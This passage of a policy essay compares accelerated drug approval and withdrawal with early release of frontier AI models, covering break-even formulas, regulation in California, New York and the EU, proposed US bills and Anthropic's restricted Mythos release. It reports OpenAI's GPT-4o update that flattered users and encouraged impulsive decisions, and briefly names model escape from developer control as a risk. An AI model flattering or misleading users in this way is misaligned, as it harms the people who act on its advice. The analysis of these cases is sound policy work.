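Regulators elsewhere have moved faster than FDA. EMA recommended revoking the authorisation for Tavneos in June (*Tavneos*, 2026), and the European Commission did so on 4 August (American Pharmaceutical Review, *EU Finalizes Tavneos Withdrawal as European Commission Confirms Data Integrity Findings*, 2026). The British regulator stopped supply to new patients on 1 September and intends to revoke the authorisation next March (MHRA, 2026). Canada is removing the drug too, but existing patients can continue taking it until May 2027 (Health Canada, *TAVNEOS (avacopan)*).

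Tavneos will stay on sale in the United States until the company removes it or the Commissioner orders its removal (FDA, 2026). The FDA proposed withdrawal in April because it no longer had proof that the drug works and because the application contained untrue statements. The liver injuries strengthened the agency's case but were not formal grounds for withdrawal.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

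OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in April 2025 is a much better argument for learning from use. The update made GPT-4o flatter its users, endorse their doubts and encourage anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

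This harm was easy to find because it appeared in ordinary conversations, and ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). The behaviour started with a particular update, so the cause was obvious, and OpenAI still controlled the model.

OpenAI had already tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The update also did well in formal tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision.

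The small trial exposed real users to the problem but failed because it counted their approval as a success, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra signal in training, and the trial relied partly on the same kind of rating.

OpenAI could restore the old model but could not undo what people had done on the new one's advice. Suppose one user in 100,000 had stopped taking a necessary medicine after the model praised the idea. Among 500 million users, that would be 5,000 people. Each of their doctors might see one case, and few would think to ask about a chatbot. The update could therefore have caused a rare harm that nobody would ever count, as well as the more frequent harm that the company corrected within days.

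### When the first case is the loss

If a model helps someone release a dangerous virus, the first case is a disaster, and a long clean record beforehand is less reassuring than it sounds. After a billion conversations without a catastrophe, the rate could still be as high as three in a billion by the rule of three. At 100 million conversations a day, that would mean about 110 catastrophes a year. Nobody expects that many, but the grounds for expecting fewer have to come from other evidence, such as what is known about the skills and equipment an attacker needs.

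Most conversations, such as requests for recipes, also don't test whether the model would help a trained biologist make a weapon. The relevant number is how many capable people have seriously tried to use it that way, which may be zero in the first months after a release.

Supporters of early release can reply that large harms often have smaller precursors. Developers can study blocked requests, closed accounts and attacks that nearly worked. This is a reasonable hope for hacking. Criminals make many attempts and most do limited damage, so a developer may see a model being misused before anyone uses it against a hospital or a power grid. There are far fewer attempts to make biological weapons. Near misses would be useful warnings there too, but it would be hard to estimate how often a near miss will become an attack.

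### A break-even calculation

Whether early release is worth the risk depends on how these possibilities weigh against its benefits. The simple model below is devised for this comparison and comes from neither the drug literature nor the AI literature. It compares releasing a product now with waiting for the result of a study. Early release pays if

*p·b·T* > (1 − *p*)·*h*·(*T* + *L*) + *q·D*

where:

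- *p* is the chance that the product is good
- *b* is the benefit per year if it is good
- *h* is the harm per year if it is bad
- *T* is the number of years until the study gives a result
- *L* is the number of years it then takes to remove a bad product
- *q* is the chance of an irreversible loss, and *D* is the size of that loss.

The left side is the benefit people would miss by waiting. The right side is the harm a bad product does while it stays on sale, plus the expected irreversible loss.

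If a product's yearly benefit when good equals its yearly harm when bad, and no loss is irreversible, early release breaks even when *p*, the probability that the product is good, equals (*T* + *L*)/(2*T* + *L*). Here *T* is the length of the study and *L* is the time removal takes. The thresholds below use a three-year study, close to the median of 3.2 years that Kaltenboeck and colleagues give for conversion. If removal takes seven months, as it did for Pepaxto after FDA's formal proposal, early release is worth the risk when the product is more than 54 per cent likely to be good. If removal takes 30 months, as it did for Makena, the threshold is 65 per cent. It rises to 70 per cent if *L* covers all four years that Makena stayed on sale after its trial failed.

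Late studies matter at least as much. Early sale can delay a study, as it often has for drugs. In that case, early release still saves people only the three years they would otherwise have waited, while the harm continues until the late result arrives. Using a longer *T* on both sides of the formula would instead make early release look slightly better, because people would also lose more by waiting for the result.

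| What happens to the study after early release | Break-even *p*, 7-month removal | Break-even *p*, 30-month removal |
|---|---|---|
| It finishes in 3 years | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| It takes 5 years | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| It never finishes, and the product sells for 12 years | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Delaying the study by two years raises the threshold about as much as a slow withdrawal does. If the study never finishes, the speed of withdrawal makes no difference, because there is no result to trigger a withdrawal.

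A good drug's benefits may not equal a bad drug's harms. Suppose that a good drug does twice as much good each year as a bad one does harm, and that *p* is 43 per cent, the share of cancer uses for which Liu and colleagues found a proven benefit. The threshold is then 37 per cent if removal takes seven months and 48 per cent if it takes 30 months. On those assumptions, early approval is worthwhile with the faster removal and harmful with the slower one. The 43 per cent figure may be too pessimistic, but the example shows that the speed of removal can determine whether early approval is worthwhile.

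An AI developer that can switch off its own model within hours has an *L* close to zero, and it may learn about common problems in months. If irreversible losses were impossible, and benefit and harm were again equal, the developer could release any model even slightly more likely to be good than bad.

A large *D* changes this. If a model is 90 per cent likely to be good, the study lasts six months and removal is immediate, early release gains an average of 0.45 years' worth of the model's benefits and causes ordinary harm equal to 0.05 years' worth, a net gain of 0.4. If the irreversible loss equals 1,000 years of benefits, its probability, *q*, must be below one in 2,500 for early release to be worthwhile. Even if the model were certain to be good in ordinary use, the limit would rise only to one in 2,000. Further evidence about everyday performance is then worth very little, and the decision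 depends almost entirely on *q*, which neither tests nor a few months of use can measure well.

The comparison should count only the extra risk from releasing early. If a developer would learn nothing relevant in another six months of testing, delay would only postpone the same danger. Waiting helps if it gives people time to improve safeguards, vaccines or software security, or to discover that they should not release the model at all.

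OpenAI would also object that the calculation leaves out what developers learn from each release about the next model. If some answers come only from use, a developer that releases nothing until it has them might wait forever. This is a strong reason to release models whose worst failures are bounded. It is a much weaker reason to release a model whose first serious failure could be irreversible, because the harm could far outweigh what the developer learned.

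### What the formal models add

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) presents an economic model of a more general version of the same choice. A product may be good or bad for society. Before release, the company pays for experiments that gradually shift the estimated probability that the product is good. After release, people keep learning from its use, perhaps at a different speed.

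An ideal planner would use three thresholds. During testing, the planner abandons the product if the probability falls below the first threshold and releases it if the probability rises above the second. After release, the planner withdraws the product if the probability falls below the third. The option to withdraw makes release more attractive, so the standards for release and withdrawal have to be chosen together.

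In the model, an unregulated company earns the same amount whether its product is good or bad, so it releases immediately and never withdraws. Henry and colleagues compare three remedies: making the company liable for harm, ordering withdrawal, and requiring approval beforehand while keeping the power to withdraw. The best combination depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the company. If those benefits are small, the regulator should approve and withdraw at the planner's thresholds and use liability to discourage excessive experimentation. If they are large, liability and strict standards would discourage useful experiments, so the regulator should drop liability and be lenient about approval and withdrawal.

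This gives some support to early approval for valuable medicines, and Henry and colleagues apply it to COVID-19 vaccines. Their model would need changes before it could be applied to frontier AI, because it assumes that a bad product does damage only while it is on the market, and it leaves out sudden losses that withdrawal cannot repair. Liability also works only if the company can pay, and no developer could pay for a large enough disaster.

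The model also assumes that everyone sees the test results. ChemoCentryx saw an unfavourable analysis that FDA did not see for more than five years, and AI developers hold most of the evidence about their own models. A regulator that planned to release early and withdraw after bad results would need a way to make sure it saw those results.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study a case closer to this problem, in which the regulator learns whether an activity harms others only after it has begun, and undoing it is costly. They work out when a regulator should promise not to review its decision later. Such a promise could make sense for a merger, because separating merged companies is expensive and the fear of it might deter good mergers. It would make little sense for a model that its developer can switch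 off. If the developer has published the weights, later review may achieve little even without such a promise, so regulators would have to rely almost entirely on the first decision.

Health economists who advise public health systems on which treatments to fund use a simpler distinction. "Approval with research" lets all suitable patients have the treatment while a study continues, whereas "only in research" limits it to patients who join the study. Approval with research is better when the treatment already looks like good value, the study can still recruit, and little would be lost if the decision had to be reversed. Only in research is better when general access would ruin the study, as it partly did with Makena, or commit the health system to costs it could not recover.

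An AI developer could similarly restrict a model to selected users who agree to close monitoring. Vetting them would reduce the chance that someone used the model to make a weapon, but having fewer users would make rare accidents harder to find. If 10,000 users each held 1,000 conversations with the model, a harm that occurs once in ten million conversations would appear once on average, and would have about a 37 per cent chance of not appearing at all.

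## What conditions would an early AI release need?

Experience with early drug approval suggests eight conditions for an early AI release: access limited to selected users, a stated minimum of evidence, follow-up studies already under way, reports due on set dates, a public statement of what remains unproven, permission that expires, penalties, and quick removal. Drug regulators have tried most of these, with mixed results. The AI versions below are extrapolations from medicine, and no drug regulator has endorsed them.

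### What each condition would mean for a model

The FDA lets a company postpone proof of benefit, but it requires well-controlled evidence that the drug affects a surrogate endpoint. An AI developer could set a similar minimum before testing a model by writing down which results would allow a limited release, which would allow a general one, and which would rule out both. The developer should require the least evidence about faults that users will soon find, such as coding errors, and the most about whether the model helps people make biological weapons.

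Kaltenboeck and colleagues' interviewees expected drugs to do badly if they had only a small effect on the surrogate endpoint, or if the company had turned to accelerated approval as a "salvage option" after failing to qualify for full approval. An early-release route for AI would need a rule to stop developers from using it for a model that had just failed the ordinary tests.

The closest precedent for follow-up studies is the rule that a confirmatory trial should be under way before approval. The FDA looks for a realistic completion date, evidence of progress and the start of enrolment. For cancer drugs, it also explains how a company can use one randomised trial for both accelerated and full approval, so it need not recruit for a second trial once the drug is on sale.

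AI developers could copy the single-trial design. Before giving a new chatbot to everyone, a developer could ask for volunteers, give the new model to a random half of them, and compare the two groups' wellbeing after three months. The other half would serve as the comparison group that researchers need to study emotional dependence, and they would lose very little because they would still have the previous model.

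The FDA's 180-day interval between progress reports is too long for an AI model that may be replaced within six months. Reports at 30 and 90 days would suit AI better. Each would have to state how many conversations the developer had checked and how many failures it had found. Someone would also have to check for missing reports, which the FDA's experience with missing annual reports suggests is substantial work.

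Accelerated approval offers little evidence about how to limit early exposure, so a better precedent is ordinary drug trials, which start with small groups and move to larger ones. An AI developer could cap the number of users, admit only vetted organisations, or open the model to everyone without letting it run programs or make payments.

Many patients don't know what remains unproven about a drug, even though its label states it, so a longer document is unlikely to help. Anthropic's safety reports already run to hundreds of pages. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes a September 2026 essay in which Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A more useful document might be a single page that lists each unanswered safety question, the study meant to answer it and the date the answer is due.

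Approvals that expire have a longer record, but a rather disappointing one, because annual renewal hasn't obviously made drug companies in Europe more likely to finish their required studies on time. But a regulator could more easily be strict with AI, because most users of a model whose permission had lapsed could go back to the previous version.

Drug regulators have seldom used the large penalties available to them. For AI, the most credible penalty may be to block a developer's next release until it delivers the study it owes for the last one. A regulator could also soften this penalty, for example by allowing the next model to be released only to a limited group.

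To remove a model quickly, the developer would have to keep the previous version ready to run, decide in advance who can order a switch back to it, and keep the new model's weights private while its permission is provisional. Someone outside the company would also need the power to order a temporary halt, with a proper hearing afterwards. The FDA's contested withdrawals have been slow, so drug regulation is more of a warning here than an example to follow.

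ICER's stricter ideas, such as a public forecast of a drug's benefit and withdrawal proceedings after a missed deadline, remain proposals even in medicine.

### What the law requires in December 2026

California, New York and the European Union do not require developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. Their laws all require developers to make disclosures and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also demand that a developer withdraw a model after release.

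California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments.

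*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this as a division of labour in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check what they say. The law is partly meant to produce evidence for later policy. Much of the verification is still to come. California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports, and it needs more people who can evaluate models.

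New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers dropped that ban in amendments that brought the act close to California's law, though New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois has a similar law.

The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Its signatories decide in advance what level of risk they will accept and send the EU's AI Office a safety report by the time they release a model.

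| Condition | Record in drug regulation | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum evidence before release | In use: proof of an effect on a surrogate, or a positive balance of benefit and risk | Developer sets its own criteria | Developer sets its own criteria | Testing is compulsory; developer sets its own criteria |
| Follow-up studies already running | In use: FDA has had the power to require this since the 2022 reform | None | None | Monitoring after release, but no set study |
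| Dated reports | In use: about every 180 days in the US, yearly in the EU | Report at release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report at release; incidents within 72 hours | Report at release, then at least every six months for a developer's most capable models; incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| Limited early exposure | Common in trials; accelerated approval limits the disease, not the number of patients | None | None | None |
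| Public statement of what is unproven | In use: drug label | Summary of risk assessments | Summary of risk assessments | Full report to the AI Office; public summary in some cases |
| Permission that expires | In use: EU conditional authorisations; Japanese regenerative medicines | None | None | None |
| Penalties | Available but seldom used | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
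| Quick removal | In use, but slow when a company objects | No power to order it | No power to order it | Commission can demand restriction, withdrawal or recall |

The largest gap is in follow-up studies. An AI developer files an incident report after somebody notices harm, whereas a drug company runs a confirmatory trial to answer a question even if nobody has noticed anything. Incident reports would therefore be much better at catching a break-in to a hospital's network than a gradual harm such as emotional dependence.

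The fines also differ greatly in size. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) links to a report that put Anthropic's revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, while three per cent of a year's revenue is almost $2 billion. No company would ignore a fine that large if it expected the Commission to impose it.

No US federal law requires a developer to evaluate a model's risks before release. The September 2026 White House accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

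### What the main proposals would add

The strictest of the current American proposals is the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, dated 4 December 2026, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. The bill would require independent safety testing before anyone used or deployed the AI systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Because it requires testing before use as well as deployment, it could cover models that a developer keeps for its own staff. The bill is closer to Hinton's position than to accelerated approval.

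Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, starts from nearly the opposite presumption. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend the model.

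A drug company has to show that its product meets the standard, but under this draft the government would have to show that a model was dangerous. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the court would decide without deferring to the department or to the independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

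The draft requires outside assessments. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. But Tech Times UK points out that the 72 hours would begin only when the evaluators finished their assessment, so they could delay reporting a danger they noticed early. Hashim considers some parts better than the rival FRONTIER Act, including those on companies' security and on AI systems that do AI research. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording that would override state laws.

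Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, on 23 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), one of the sponsors, developers would publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model and would report critical safety incidents. The government would license the organisations that check the largest developers, whereas evaluators under Anthropic's draft could certify themselves. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, so a developer could no longer pay a single fine and continue the violation.

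Six weeks after the leak, Amodei proposed a much stronger plan than his company's draft. As Stanton describes it, developers would assess a model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the model. If the government found an unacceptable risk to the public, it could block the model's release, or even its training or internal use. The government would have to follow a defined administrative process, which Amodei wants as a protection against arbitrary or secret decisions.

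This would give the United States something like the FDA's power to refuse a drug, and it would also cover the danger from unreleased models. However, the plan is weaker on follow-up than on permission, because none of Amodei's five principles requires a particular study to be completed by a particular date after release.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, prefers an industry-funded body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reports that developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous biological, cyber and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for deployment in the United States. In July 2026 the White House was reviewing a similar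 proposal.

### Cost, delay, capture and foreign competition

Companies have objected to the cost of outside checks. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules in an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act. The bill's supporters reply that its duties increase with a developer's size and fall mainly on the few companies at the frontier. This largely answers concerns about the cost to small firms, as long as the rules don't also cover everyone who adapts a frontier model.

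The objection about delay is harder to dismiss, because if a model is a company's newest for six months, a 30-day review takes up a sixth of that time. Developers could avoid much of the loss by giving reviewers access during training. Anthropic's conduct also suggests that a leading company can survive short delays. Stanton reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on improving future models. The company also postponed training its next model from November to January to work on security and alignment, and it says no incident prompted the change.

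Critics use "capture" for two problems. In one, the regulator becomes too friendly to the companies it oversees. In the other, auditors weaken their checks to win business. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, fears that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The Council on Foreign Relations raises a similar concern, citing the credit-rating agencies that debt issuers paid before the 2008 financial crisis. It suggests that only neutral funders should pay for writing the safety standards, while the industry could fund shared testing equipment. Drug companies' fees pay for a large part of the FDA's reviews, so a regulator can take industry money and still be serious, but Congress decides what the FDA must require.

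In the other kind of capture, rules protect established companies from new rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Amodei has an interest in rules that Anthropic could meet more easily than a newcomer could. But the plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own models, which a company that only wanted protection from competitors would have reason to avoid. Hashim's reading of the October draft, that it protected Anthropic from the government, fits the text better.

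The foreign objection is mainly that Chinese developers might catch up while American ones wait for permission. According to Stanton, Amodei would combine domestic rules with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. He would also stop Chinese companies from using American data centres remotely, protect model weights from theft, and act against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's outputs. If those measures worked, the United States could accept somewhat slower releases, but otherwise every month of review would reduce the American lead.

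Drug law deals with foreign companies by controlling access to the market. A European or Chinese manufacturer needs FDA approval to sell in the United States, so American manufacturers don't lose their home market by obeying the rules. AI law could treat a foreign company's online service the same way, but this would have little effect on a foreign model whose weights Americans could download.

Political opposition may matter more in the near term. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek he expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation the new Congress passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate with Democrats on safety.

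### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company instead gave access to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, whose partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software could also use the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

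The partners were supposed to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic also wanted time to develop safeguards against dangerous uses, and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. It had good reason to give a small group the model first, because the partners had an urgent use for it and their repairs would protect many people without access to it.

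On 9 June, about nine weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The model's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. The same month, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that Mythos Preview was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

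A follow-up study could have settled the question raised by that second finding. Anthropic could have assigned Mythos Preview to a random half of the participating software projects and an older model to the rest, then counted how many confirmed flaws each group found per hour of work. The partners could reasonably have objected that projects with the older model might stay vulnerable for longer. Anthropic could have addressed this by swapping the groups after a few weeks.

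The release satisfied some of the eight conditions. Anthropic limited exposure, kept the weights private, could end access quickly and published a long account of its tests. But no outside body had set the minimum evidence for a wider release or could postpone it. The partners' access had no expiry date that a regulator could enforce, and the company faced no penalty if its 90-day report was late. Anthropic did not have to publish its findings before the wider release, and it released Fable 5 about four weeks before the report was due.

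Anthropic may still have made the right decision. The partners had a nine-week head start, and the general release had protections that the restricted release was partly meant to help develop. But if the decision had been wrong, the public would have depended on Anthropic itself to notice the mistake, disclose it and give up the revenue.

### Withholding payment until proof arrives

Insurers can put pressure on a drug company without changing the approval. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that insurers often limit access to drugs with accelerated approval because they see high prices for uncertain benefits. Patients and manufacturers see these limits as an unfair delay. The drugs account for an estimated 2.5 to 16 per cent of prescription spending, depending on the insurer and the setting.

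Medicare's response to Aduhelm shows how strong an incentive payment rules can be. In April 2022, Medicare decided to pay for amyloid-removing drugs with accelerated approval only for patients in randomised trials. It would cover drugs with full approval much more widely, provided that doctors submitted data on their patients. Leqembi gained full approval in July 2023, and the wider coverage began the same day. Leqembi's maker therefore had little hope of a large American market until the confirmatory trial succeeded, even though FDA already allowed it to sell the drug.

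A partial payment can also change a company's incentives. In the earlier example of a drug earning $200 million a year, with a three-in-four chance of success, a year's delay at full price gained the company $50 million on average. Now let *A* be the full yearly earnings, *p* the chance of success and *f* the fraction of those earnings that the company receives before proof. If the drug is going to fail, a year's delay brings in *fA*. If it is going to succeed, the delay costs (1 − *f*)*A*. The average gain from delay is:

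(1 − *p*)·*fA* − *p*·(1 − *f*)*A* = (*f* − *p*)·*A*

Delay stops being profitable when *f* falls to *p*, which here means 75 per cent of full earnings. At half earnings, a year's delay costs the company $50 million. ICER's paper suggests paying a drug's expected value. For a drug that either works fully or not at all, this would make *f* equal to *p*, so the company would neither gain nor lose by delaying. But a company may know more than insurers about its drug's chance of success. If it privately put that chance at 40 per cent, it would still expect to gain $70 million from a year's delay at the 75 per cent price.

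England uses a gentler version of this lever for cancer. Its Cancer Drugs Fund pays for some promising drugs while researchers collect more evidence, and the health service then decides whether to keep paying. In the United States, Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, has less leverage because states must generally cover FDA-approved drugs, including those with accelerated approval.

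Large AI buyers, such as governments, banks and hospital groups, could similarly pay a reduced price for a new model until the developer delivered its 90-day safety report, or restrict the model to low-risk work until then. Developers often charge by use, so a buyer could reduce its spending immediately. Buyers could also ask for the same list of open questions so that each didn't have to write its own.

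Pressure from buyers would work best for evidence that the buyers need themselves. Medicare wants to know whether a drug helps the patients it pays for, and a bank wants to know whether a model will leak its customers' data. The bank has much less reason to pay for proof that the model won't help a stranger make a biological weapon. It also competes with other banks, and might not want to wait while they used the newest model. Private buyers who jointly refused a model could face trouble under competition law.

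Governments are the most likely exception, because they buy a great deal of software and also bear much of the cost of epidemics and large cyberattacks. They could make payment depend on studies of harm to outsiders. Insurers that cover businesses against AI-related claims would have a similar motive, unless they excluded the largest risks from their policies. But much of the demand for AI comes from individual subscribers, who have no equivalent of Medicare to bargain for them.
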